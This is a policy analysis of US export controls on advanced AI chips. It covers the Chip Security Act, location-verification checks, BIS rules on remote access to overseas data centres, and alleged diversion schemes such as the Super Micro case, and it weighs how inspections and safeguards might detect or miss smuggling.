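In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a technology trade group, accepts that companies have valid commercial reasons to verify where their chips are. But he worries that a government mandate would make foreign customers think Washington was tightening its control over American AI, and that Chinese companies could then advertise their products as "tracking-free". Flynn calls the doubts that allies already have about American technology "unfounded", but companies can still lose sales because of them.

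He also objects that the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification", or checking what work a chip is doing. A foreign ministry that rents American computing power might fear that its cloud provider would have to report the ministry's work to the US government. Checks on use would help with the problem of remote access, so customers may be least willing to give the information that Washington most needs.

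Even a small loss of customers could cost more than the checks. A GB300 cost about $29,000 by the estimate for the Gulf sales, and about $45,000 by the Malaysian trade records for Megaspeed that Bloomberg reported, according to Freedom Bunker. The highest estimate for running the landmark servers for a year is $12.5 million. The lost revenue would exceed that if the mandate drove away buyers of 440 GB300s at the lower price, or 280 at the higher one.

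Higher sales limits could make up for such losses. In an earlier example, BIS let a country buy 20,000 chips a year, and a safeguard with a 10% chance of undetected failure justified raising the limit to about 34,500. If demand was high enough to fill the new limit, American companies would still sell more than before even if buyers of 40% of those chips refused the safeguard. But if BIS kept the limit at 20,000 and buyers of 5% of the chips left, the companies would lose 1,000 sales a year. The Act doesn't guarantee any increase in sales, so chipmakers have a good commercial reason to oppose it even if they would accept safeguards in exchange for higher limits.

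There is little evidence that buyers would leave. Neither Flynn nor O'Grady names a buyer that refused an American chip, or switched to another supplier, because of a safeguard. Flynn points to countries that want to replace American software with open-source alternatives and to others that have banned certain American software from government use. They did so without any chip-tracking law. The examples show that distrust exists, but not how much a location check would add to it.

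China's reaction comes closest to the effect Flynn fears. In 2025 its top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia over whether location features could act as backdoors into secure systems, which Nvidia firmly denied. When President Trump said in December that he would allow H200 sales to China, TRT World reported that analysts doubted Chinese authorities would let companies buy them amid the increased scrutiny. Congress had not passed any tracking requirement, so the proposals alone were enough to raise suspicion.

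Chinese purchases did not last, but that doesn't show that fear of backdoors ended them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia said in November 2026 it had stopped selling the H200s it had licences for. China had other reasons to discourage the purchases, including its wish to build up its own chipmakers. And since the safeguards are meant to keep smuggled chips out of China, China's attitude is a poor guide to what buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf would accept.

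The UAE's behaviour is more relevant. G42 volunteered to build a system that would show American officials where its chips were and track the work done on them, which goes well beyond a ping. It was trying to win Washington's approval, so it may not have been comfortable with being watched. Its offer still suggests that a buyer will accept intrusive checks to get the best chips, though a buyer with a good alternative might not.

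Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds should provide better evidence once it takes effect. If cloud companies in Southeast Asia accept Fleet Intelligence and keep buying, Flynn's prediction will look weaker. He could reasonably answer that customers object less to a supplier's rule than to a government's.

Opponents also cite the growth of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman, wrote in Townhall that it shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He gives no source for either number, and chip counts do not measure computing power. Huawei shipped those chips inside China, where American limits on sales had left customers needing another supplier, and Tiahrt himself blames those limits for the increase. Even if his numbers are right, the increase is not evidence that foreign buyers reject chips with safeguards,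 although it suggests that Huawei could eventually have more chips to export.

### The comparison with satellites

Tiahrt bases his main argument on a law he voted for in 1998. After reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress put commercial satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for missiles and fighter jets. A single American component could then bring a foreign satellite under US licensing, so foreign manufacturers found other suppliers and advertised "ITAR-free" satellites with no American parts.

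According to Tiahrt, Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the rules. By then the Defense and State departments had concluded that the rules were harming American industry and national security, but officials could not change requirements that Congress had written into law.

The comparison supports Flynn's point about marketing. Satellite buyers paid to avoid American parts because using them required Washington's permission, whether or not they thought the parts were dangerous. A "tracking-free" chip could appeal to buyers for the same reason. The effects of the 1998 law were also slow to appear, so the lack of defections so far is little reassurance.

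Chip buyers have fewer alternatives than satellite buyers had. European companies could already build good satellites in 1998 and only had to replace their American parts. A country that wants advanced AI chips without American controls has few suppliers outside China, because BIS also claims authority over chips that TSMC and others make using American technology. Flynn describes a choice between higher-performance American products and Chinese ones that customers may see as more private. Most buyers would probably put up with a weekly ping to get the faster chips, but fewer would if the Chinese ones caught up.

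The Chip Security Act is also more flexible than the satellite law, because Commerce could choose among several kinds of safeguard and could waive the requirements under certain conditions without another vote in Congress. Tiahrt compares all three chip measures in the defence bill to the satellite law, but the comparison fits the AI Overwatch Act better. That act would stop sales of some chips, whereas the Chip Security Act would add a check to chips that exporters could still sell.

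### More investigators instead of a mandate

Flynn and Tiahrt both propose tougher enforcement in place of the Act. Flynn wants Congress to give BIS more money and staff. Tiahrt wants investigators to concentrate on prohibited buyers and the intermediaries who supply them, with help from industry and allied governments. This would require no new feature on the chip and put less of the burden on honest customers.

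The $12.5 million for the largest landmark network would pay for about 52 new employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security for a year, based on the Congressional Budget Office's average of $240,000 each. They could investigate a shell company before it received its chips, while a ping only works once a chip is running. But they could not check the location of 100,000 chips every week, and without a register of locations or a missed ping to alert them, they might not know which data centre to visit first.

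## The case for limiting chip sales whatever safeguards the chips carry

Some lawmakers and advocacy groups want chips to carry safeguards but oppose allowing more sales in exchange. They think BIS should assume the safeguards might fail when it decides how many chips companies can sell abroad, and to whom. Under that approach, a better location check would not justify more sales.

Few of those who want to limit chip sales oppose safeguards themselves. Senator Warren backs both the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, and Brian Mast, whose committee approved the Chip Security Act, introduced the House version of the Overwatch Act. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who used to chair that committee, goes further and says such sales should not be legal. "We are arming China by selling these chips," he told Fox News, according to Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over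 Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026).

### The number of chips as a ceiling on losses

Safeguards reduce the chance that smugglers will get a chip, but the number of chips shipped limits how many they could get. If BIS lets 20,000 chips into a country and every check there fails, restricted users gain at most 20,000 chips, whether someone copied the keys, bribed an auditor or found an unforeseen attack. BIS can rely on this limit without knowing the chance of an undetected failure, which nobody has estimated well.

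Under the bargain, officials would raise the limit on chip sales as they became more confident in the safeguard. If they were wrong about it, greater confidence would lead to a larger loss, because they would have allowed more chips to be sold.

An effective ceiling on chip sales is hard to set. A limit of 20,000 chips a year allows up to 100,000 to build up in five years. A limit on one country also does little if smugglers can buy the same chips in countries with looser rules. The controls on China failed this way in 2024, when BIS allowed almost no advanced chips into the country but smugglers brought in perhaps 100,000. To cap what is lost if the safeguards fail, BIS would have to limit the total stock of chips in every country from which smugglers could plausibly take them.

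### A rented data centre

The other argument is that a location check cannot show who is using a chip that has not moved. Suppose a Malaysian company legally imports 10,000 H100s and installs them in Johor. A Chinese AI developer that could not lawfully buy the chips rents all of them for a year. Its engineers in Shenzhen upload their data, train a model and download the result. At 10 gigabits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 13 minutes to transfer.

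The data centre would pass every location check in the Chip Security Act. A landmark server in Singapore would receive signed replies within a millisecond or so, an inspector would find all 10,000 chips in their racks, and the owner could truthfully declare that every chip was accounted for. The safeguard would be working as designed, so BIS would have no failure to detect, but the Chinese developer would still have trained its model on chips that the export controls are meant to keep from it.

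Better location checks might even increase this kind of use by making smuggling harder and renting more attractive. National Law Review questions why anyone would smuggle chips into China if they could sell the computing power there, apparently within the law.

Renting chips gives a restricted user less than owning them would. The company running the data centre can end the contract, and Washington can put pressure on that company. A Chinese military laboratory might also hesitate to put secret work on a foreign company's machines. But cutting off a customer does not undo the training it has already finished.

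### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is the government's main answer to this problem. It requires a licence once a data centre gives Chinese companies access to computing power equivalent to about 750 H100s. The 10,000 chips in Johor have roughly 13 times that much.

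An exporter cannot avoid the requirement by not asking questions. According to WilmerHale, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a violation if a foreign data centre will not or cannot provide enough information about its customers.

If the Malaysian company signed up its Chinese customer only after the chips had arrived, BIS would treat the change of use as a new transfer, for which the company itself would need a licence. American cloud companies are not exempt. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face export restrictions.

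The rule does not ban renting to Chinese companies, because BIS will consider applications case by case. It also leaves some gaps, because BIS adds up only the computing power that Chinese companies receive at one data centre, or at several that operate as one. Ten unconnected data centres could each rent Chinese companies 700 H100s without a licence. A developer would struggle to train one large model across the ten sites, but it could serve customers or run many smaller experiments on the 7,000 chips. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

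Data centres that only run commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat. But a GPU that ranks videos one week can train a language model the next, and a location check would not detect the change.

BIS has no technical means of seeing any of this. It relies on exporters and data centres to find out who owns their customers, and a Chinese company could rent through an intermediary. The rule covers indirect access, including cases where a permitted customer trains models for a Chinese company, but someone still has to discover the arrangement. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, which may make their governments more willing to look for it.

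### Legal doubts and the Remote Access Security Act

WilmerHale questions whether existing law supports every part of BIS's November rule, because BIS itself had earlier advised that its rules did not reach cloud services. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements, including data centres where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power. It says companies that broke the rule "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable. If a court rejected them, BIS would find it harder to act against data centres that Chinese customers were using before November 2026.

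The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of the doubt. The House has passed it, but it has not become law. It would let Commerce require licences for remote access to controlled equipment if the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Commerce could then regulate the rental directly, without having to treat a new customer as a transfer of the hardware.

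The bill is not among the three chip measures that Senator Scott approved for the defence bill, and it will lapse unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. The AI Overwatch Act has its own provisions on remote access, which Senator Dave McCormick supports, so part of the idea may become law that way.

### The approvals for Chinese buyers

Location checks do not help with chips that BIS has licensed for sale in China. The Chip Security Act only requires safeguards to show whether a chip has gone to a prohibited country illegally, and a licensed H200 in a Chinese data centre is there legally.

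On 19 November 2026 Mast used his powers under export control law to publish the licensing records for these sales. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), chipmakers had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, between December 2025 and May 2026.

Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) lists some of the buyers. Nvidia could ship 75,000 H200s to Alibaba and about as many to each of Tencent and ByteDance. AMD received similar approvals for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The ride-hailing company Didi could buy 24,780 chips from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD. These licences alone cover about 475,000 chips. The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests a cap on each supplier's sales to any one buyer.

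The four companies the committee highlighted are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales.

*U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", and nobody has published the number of chips that arrived. Nvidia says it has stopped selling H200s to China, which suggests that it did sell some. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Even if all of that came from H200s at an assumed price of $25,000 each, it would be fewer than 100,000 chips.

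The approvals still show how many chips policy would allow. If every approved chip had arrived, Chinese companies would have gained nearly nine times as many chips in six months of licensing as smugglers are thought to have brought in during 2024. To people who want limits, the debate over location checks therefore looks like a distraction from a much larger legal route.

### How Congress could limit sales

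Under the House version of the AI Overwatch Act, a chipmaker would still apply to Commerce for a licence, but Commerce would have to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China and other adversaries. Congress could block the licence in that time by passing a joint resolution. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, says Congress has reviewed arms sales this way since 1976.

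The arms-sales precedent also shows how weak the review could be. The president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, President Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. An administration determined to sell chips could probably defeat a resolution in the same way. But Congress would at least hear of a licence before Commerce approved it, whereas Mast published the records of the H200 approvals about six months after the last of them.

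The 18-month block on Blackwell-class sales, in the version negotiators cleared for the defence bill, is a firmer limit because it would apply whatever safeguards the chips carried. It would not by itself stop sales of the older H200, which made up much of what BIS approved.

The Senate sponsor, Jim Banks, had earlier proposed the Gain AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to fill American companies' orders for AI chips before sending any to China. If Nvidia could make 100,000 of a chip in a quarter and American companies ordered 120,000, none would go to China. If they ordered only 70,000, the other 30,000 could. Such a limit protects American buyers from shortages, but it depends on their demand rather than on the danger of selling to China, so it would loosen whenever the American market slowed.

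Congress dropped the Gain AI Act from the 2025 defence bill after Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support. At the December 2026 hearing, Huang told senators that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Banks then told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the bill, and Huang said he did not know its details. The House version of the Overwatch Act keeps a weaker form of the idea, requiring Commerce to certify that a licence would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers.

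A numerical cap would be the most direct limit. The AI Diffusion Rule had country caps, but the November rule that formally replaced it has none. BIS can refuse or delay shipments to Malaysia and the four other countries where it now requires licences, and to Emirati buyers outside its approved list. But an exemption lets American companies send any number of chips to their own data centres in those five countries if the supplier files monthly reports.

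### The replies

Critics of this view answer that companies can evade limits too. According to The Standard, Chinese companies have repeatedly found ways around American restrictions. Tighter limits also make each smuggled chip more valuable. In the earlier example, an attack on a safeguard became profitable at about 530 chips, but about 260 would be enough if scarcity doubled the premium smugglers earned on each chip. BIS would also struggle to enforce a limit on a country without knowing where the chips there had gone, so supporters of limits have good reason to want location checks as well.

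Another objection to limits is that they push buyers towards Chinese suppliers, whose output is growing. Supporters of limits want to slow that growth through the Match Act, which would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Its success would depend on the Netherlands and Japan, where the main foreign toolmakers are based. The Act provides for talks with allies first, then directs the administration to impose the controls on foreign companies anyway.

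Limits may also reduce American influence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated its commitment to spreading American technology around the world for legitimate uses when it announced the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). One argument for renting chips to Chinese developers is that they would then depend on American chips that stayed outside China and that suppliers could switch off. Case-by-case licensing allows for such rentals. The argument is stronger for renting out capacity to run finished models, because that access ends with the contract, than for renting out capacity to train new models, which the developers can keep.

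The hardest objection to answer is that the United States can both cap chip sales and require safeguards. The Diffusion Rule did both, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* lists "verifiable safeguards" against military use among the bill's main provisions. Even Nvidia accepted both in principle in its 30 November statement on Fleet Intelligence.

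The remaining disagreement is over whether a safeguard should ever raise the cap. No safeguard can raise it if BIS sets the cap by the worst loss the country could accept. If BIS instead sets it by the loss it expects, a good safeguard can justify a much higher cap, but BIS might also raise the cap by mistake for a safeguard it overrates. As a middle course, a cautious regulator could raise the cap only after independent testers had tried and failed to defeat the safeguard. Even then, a location check would justify more sales only to a data centre whose customers BIS already knew.

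## Whether anyone would notice that a safeguard had been defeated

A safeguard can justify larger sales only if BIS would find out fairly soon that someone had defeated it. Supporters of the Chip Security Act expect a defeated check to leave traces that investigators can follow, while those who want firm limits on sales expect a well-organised smuggler to leave none. Chipmakers worry more that honest customers will come under suspicion when a check fails for an ordinary reason. The Gulf agreements rely on operators to report trouble themselves.

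### Alarms, silence and false passes

How quickly BIS notices depends on what it sees when a safeguard fails.

| What BIS sees | Innocent explanation | Explanation to fear | Natural response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm: a result that contradicts the approved location | An error in the records | Someone has moved the chip | Investigate |
| Silence: no reply, or one too slow to rule anything out | Storage, transport, repair, a power cut | Someone has moved the chip or switched off the check | Wait, then ask the owner |
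| Pass | The chip is where it should be | Copied keys, replicas, a bribed auditor, a false declaration | None, and sales continue |

An alarm is the easiest signal to act on. If a chip registered in Abu Dhabi answered a landmark server in Hong Kong within 5 milliseconds, it could not be in the Gulf. An alarm can also come from outside the safeguard. Around the start of December 2026, Gigabyte, which builds servers around Nvidia's processors, said that a server found in Shanghai had first been shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). That kind of alarm comes late, after the chips have reached China.

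Silence is harder to interpret because legitimately held chips also stop responding when they are in transit, in storage or under repair. Suppose that 100,000 chips are abroad, 3,000 legitimately held ones are offline in a given week, and smugglers have stolen another 500. BIS then has a list of 3,500 unresponsive chips, of which only one in seven is stolen. If it waits eight weeks and all but 150 of the legitimately held chips come back online, the list shrinks to 650, and about three-quarters of those are stolen. Waiting makes the list more accurate but gives the smugglers two more months.

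BIS could notice sooner by looking for patterns. If 500 chips at one site stop reporting on the same day, BIS should call the site sooner than it would if those chips were spread over fifty sites. BIS must also know which chips should be reporting. Without the central registry that IAPS recommends, it could not tell a chip that never reported from one that never left the factory.

The worst result is a false pass, where a chip passes its check even though the safeguard has been defeated. Nobody then has a reason to investigate, so the failure can go unnoticed for as long as the chips are useful. Security researchers have already published attacks that defeat attestation on some data-centre processors, so BIS cannot treat a chip's signed reply as conclusive.

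False passes may still leave statistical traces, because real chips break. At the replacement rate of about 0.45% a year given earlier, 2,000 chips would need 13 or 14 replacements in eighteen months. If ordinary computers were answering in their place and the owner reported no replacements, that would be suspicious. BIS could spot this only if it collected repair records, and an owner could invent some breakdowns to avoid suspicion, so the method would mostly catch careless cheats.

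### The Super Micro case

The best public evidence on how long a deception can last comes from a criminal case. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed sales in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025 at the direction of the men charged, while pretending to be the end user. Prosecutors say that a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they went to China, and that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

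Most of this is still allegation. Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts under a deal with prosecutors. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says that its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme. Sun's plea makes it hard to doubt that some servers were diverted, but no court has tested the claims about Liaw and Chang.

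The indictment dates the scheme from around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. US Commerce Department officials inspected Company-1's supposed stock in December 2025, and prosecutors filed the charges on 17 March 2026. If those dates are right, the scheme ran for about 26 months before the inspection and 29 months before the charges.

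Some people at Super Micro were suspicious much earlier. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the court papers, describes compliance staff who put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it seem Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it bought. If the allegations are true, the company's checks did raise concerns, but the accused men were senior enough to override them.

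The orders were also conspicuously large. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that one dollar in every 20 that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from the alleged front company. If each server cost $400,000 and drew 10 kilowatts, $2.5 billion would buy 6,250 servers, which would need about 62 megawatts before cooling. A regulator could have checked the local power company's bills to see whether the site named in the false lease was using that much electricity.

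The inspectors looked at boxes, and prosecutors say the group staged thousands of non-working replicas for Super Micro's own audit in August 2025 and reused some of them for the Commerce Department's inspection in December. Avellar and Grunewald report that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Sun allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer.

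The Justice Department did not say in its announcement what first exposed the scheme, or whether either set of inspectors believed what they saw. It said surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing the replicas. Prosecutors brought charges only three months after the December inspection, so Commerce may already have been suspicious when its officer arrived. The case shows that a determined group will try to fool inspectors, but it is weaker evidence that the replicas fooled the government.

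Ping-based checks would probably have made this scheme much harder. The replicas could not have signed a reply, so none of the servers in the warehouse would have responded. But Company-1 was supposedly storing them, which would have been an innocent explanation. Even a deadline for new chips to report would have helped BIS only if it had refused to keep accepting "still in storage" month after month.

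Company-1 may not have looked like a shell company, either. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), relying on unnamed sources, identified it as OBON of Bangkok, a key company in Thailand's national AI effort, and named Alibaba as one of several end customers. According to Reuters' *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Alibaba issued a denial. If Bloomberg is right, a buyer's good standing with its own government is poor evidence of where its chips go.

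### Other ways a diversion comes to light

A much simpler check stopped another alleged scheme before any chips shipped. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged*, one defendant ordered servers in October 2023. In February 2024 the chipmaker could not verify the Thai end user for 600 of them, and the sale fell through. The defendant allegedly tried again in April with a second Thai company and 500 servers, and that deal also failed. The chipmaker's check came about four months after the first order, while the Super Micro scheme allegedly lasted more than two years.

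Insiders can weaken that kind of check, because a company declaration depends on the staff who prepare it. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over exports of servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to China. One worked for Nvidia and two for Super Micro, according to Evertiq's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). These are charges, not convictions, but prosecutors in two countries have now accused industry staff of helping smugglers.

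Megaspeed, the Singapore company behind the November scandal at Nvidia, is a harder case because most of what is public about its alleged role in supplying China comes from the press. The claim that one of its former executives was a Chinese intelligence asset is an assessment by officials, not a court finding. Even if Bloomberg is right that Nvidia left about 50,000 of the chips it sold to Megaspeed out of its reports to the US government, that does not prove the chips went to China, because they might be in a Malaysian data centre where nobody recorded them properly.

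The reported gap still matters for safeguards because a BIS registry based on those reports would have omitted 50,000 chips. BIS would not have noticed when those chips failed to respond to a check, because it would not have expected a response from them. Journalists and government sources brought Megaspeed to public attention, and no chip-level check is known to have played a part. Press reports do not establish when any diversion began, so the time to discovery is unknown.

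The known cases probably make discovery look faster than it is. A scheme that lasted 29 months is on record only because someone caught it, and the record leaves out schemes that nobody has caught, which have no end date. Two to two and a half years is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a large scheme lasts if it is caught, but it is too low as an average for all large schemes.

### What the IAPS ratings cover

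In a paper first published by IAPS, Avellar and Grunewald rated the main ways to check a chip's location. The last two columns below are not part of their ratings.

| Method | Rating | What a cheat must produce | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Convincing machines, or a corrupt inspector | Anything between visits |
| Video check, by fixed camera or guided tour | Medium | A convincing live picture | Whether the machines work |
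| Random return request | High | The right chip within 24 to 48 hours | Small thefts |
| Ping-based check | High | A signed and timely reply | Chips in storage or transit |
| Review of export documents | Low | Forged paperwork | Most things that happen after delivery |

A method is rated "High" if state-linked organisations, companies that buy through intermediaries, and brokers who exist to sell to prohibited buyers would all find it difficult to evade. It is rated "Medium" if a sophisticated adversary could get around it. The two researchers based the ratings on their judgement rather than on tests. For pings, "High" looks fair against a broker with a warehouse but too high against a state intelligence service, given the published attacks on attestation.

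The rating for inspections also assumes that they are done well. The alleged replicas carried the right labels and serial numbers, so an inspector who checked only those would have passed them. The paper recommends that inspectors check the staff on site against names sent in advance, look for tampering on the labels, and test whether the equipment works. It adds that inspectors could screen chips by serial number first, then confirm with a signed reply from a powered-on chip.

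Inspectors also need to know how many chips they should find. BIS's licence and shipping records show how many chips went to a buyer, but not how many the buyer holds now. BIS already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres in one of its trusted-buyer programmes, and could ask the same of others.

Random return requests avoid the problem of a staged warehouse, because the buyer has to send the chips to the inspector. Sampling is good at detecting large thefts, as the earlier example of 2,000 missing chips out of 10,000 showed, but poor at detecting small ones. If only 100 of the 10,000 were missing, a request for 20 chips would have an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and BIS would need to request about 300 to raise the chance to 95%.

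American diplomatic posts would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a chip carrying another chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where diversion is likely, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. They would also require owners to send chips by an established courier, which would make it harder to ship a chip from somewhere it should not be.

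Fixed cameras record on days when nobody is visiting, an advantage that video's "Medium" rating may hide. A guided tour or an inspection shows only the moment that the auditor asked to see. The clearest published evidence of the staging at Company-1's warehouse is camera footage. The paper proposes cameras whose identity can be verified and that are placed in view of one another, so that anyone who interfered with one would appear on another.

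### Predictable visits and too few inspectors

An owner who knows the date of an inspection has to look honest only on that day. Prosecutors say Sun and the broker prepared the replicas ahead of the Commerce visit, and the reuse of the August replicas in December suggests that, with enough warning, one set can serve many inspections. If inspectors might arrive on any day, the owner needs a complete set of replicas at every site at all times, along with staff who can keep up the pretence.

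Surprise inspections are difficult to arrange abroad. American officials cannot enter a foreign warehouse without the owner's consent, and they usually need help from the host government. Getting either can take time, and word of the visit can leak. BIS could make consent to unannounced visits a condition of sale. A shorter notice period would also help, since a day's warning leaves little time to set up thousands of servers for show.

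Inspectors can also visit the wrong places. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material, missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because it relied on inspections of individual facilities. It later began using a wide range of information about each country's nuclear capabilities. For chips, that would mean comparing inspection results with customs data, electricity use and the buyer's finances.

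BIS has few people to check whether safeguards have been defeated. The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 financial year, but the paper argues that even this would not fully close its resource gap, and describes its technology as outdated. The Congressional Budget Office expected the Chip Security Act to add ten employees, but they would also have rules and reports to write.

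Suppose that all ten did nothing but inspect. They work in pairs, and each visit takes two weeks with the travel and paperwork, so the five teams make about 120 visits a year. If 600 sites hold controlled chips, BIS can visit a fifth of them each year. When it picks sites at random, the average time before it visits a particular site is five years. If a visit sees through good staging 70% of the time, the average time to discovery is:

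1 / (0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 7 years

The chips would be close to obsolete by then. The number of sites and the success rate are guesses, but ten inspectors would not be enough on their own under any plausible values.

The paper proposes using the checks in layers. Pings would run continuously, and BIS would order a video check or a visit when something looked wrong. This is a sensible use of scarce inspectors when a site raises an alarm or stops responding, but a site that gives false passes would never look wrong, so no inspector would go there. To catch such a site, BIS would have to reserve some visits for sites with perfect records.

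A small reserve of random visits could be worth having even though it would rarely catch a given cheat. Suppose BIS makes 30 of its 120 annual visits to sites chosen at random from the 600 that have passed every check. Each site has a 5% chance of a visit. If 20 sites were using the same method to fake their pings, the chance of visiting at least one of them in a year would be about 64%. One discovery would show BIS that the safeguard no longer worked, and BIS could then re-examine every site that depended on it.

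Outside auditors could add many more visits. BIS has no system for accrediting them, though the paper proposes one. Such a system would need to keep out "friendly" auditors like the one in the allegation. If the buyer chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who finds missing chips loses a customer. BIS could avoid much of this conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself and collecting the fee from the exporter.

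### What the Act would do about a missing answer

The amendment that Huizenga offered in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 only partly addresses this question. Under it, Commerce's final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS whenever a safeguard fails to confirm that a chip has not gone illegally to a prohibited country. That wording is good because an owner would have to report the missing confirmation even if nothing proved that the chip had moved.

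But Commerce could leave the duty out. If it included one, the amendment would require it to allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair the safeguard, without setting a number of days. With monthly checks and 30 days for repairs, a chip could be missing for two months before BIS heard about it. Weekly checks and a 14-day limit would cut that to three weeks.

The amendment also does not settle who would have to report, and Commerce would ask for public comments on which kinds of companies should have that duty. BIS would see a missing reply directly if it ran the landmark servers. But if the owner held the results, as Nvidia has described for Fleet Intelligence, BIS would have to rely on owners to report, including any who were smugglers.

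The amendment does not require BIS to investigate a chip that stops responding, hold back the next shipment or presume diversion after a long silence. Commerce could write such consequences into the rule, and breaching the rule would breach export control law, but a chip's silence would not itself be a breach. The reporting duty would not help if a defeated safeguard still gave a passing result, because there would appear to be nothing to report.

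The reporting duty could also cover evidence that someone had tried to disable, fake or get around a safeguard, even before any chip went missing. For example, a data centre might find that a technician had opened several machines without permission. An honest operator with a dishonest employee would have good reason to report this, so the provision would be more useful at a company such as Microsoft than at a front company.

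### When one trick beats two checks

Two checks are much better than one if a cheat needs a different trick for each. If a cheat has a 10% chance of fooling the pings and an independent 30% chance of fooling an inspector, the chance of fooling both is 3%. But if the trick that beats the pings also beats the inspector, the chance is still 10%, and the second check adds expense without adding protection.

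| Way to cheat | Checks it could defeat alone | Checks that would need a second trick |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the chips' secret keys | Pings, and signed replies during an inspection | Random returns, or a visit that tests the chips' computing power |
| Non-working replicas | An inspection that reads only labels | Pings, or a test of computing power |
| Corrupt insiders at the seller or buyer | Company declarations, internal audits | Pings to servers run by BIS, or an inspector chosen by BIS |
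| A bribed outside auditor | That auditor's inspections and video checks | Pings, random returns |
| Diversion before installation | Pings, unless new chips have a deadline to report | Customs records, or a visit to the warehouse |

Copied keys cause the least obvious problem. Requiring a signed reply in front of the inspector would expose a non-working replica, but not an ordinary computer that held a copied key. The ping and the signed reply rely on the same secret, so that computer would pass both checks. An inspector could instead ask a random sample of machines to do a large calculation that only genuine AI chips could finish in the time allowed. A cheat would then need to keep real chips in the racks, which would remove most of the reason to steal chips.

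In the events alleged at Super Micro, the compliance holds, the internal audits and the leases all passed through people whom the same two executives could influence. The Commerce inspection was the only one of these checks that the executives did not help to run, and the charges came soon after it. A ping to a BIS server would also have been independent of them, since a sales manager cannot order the server to accept a missing signature.

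A smuggling ring that is good at paperwork and packing probably cannot extract keys from thousands of chips, so pings and well-run inspections together would stop most commercial schemes or at least raise an alarm. A state could hire people who can do both, and BIS might then learn of the failure only from an informant, an intelligence source or a chip that turned up in the wrong country.

The June amendment would not require two checks, and for some buyers the only one could be a declaration prepared by their own staff.

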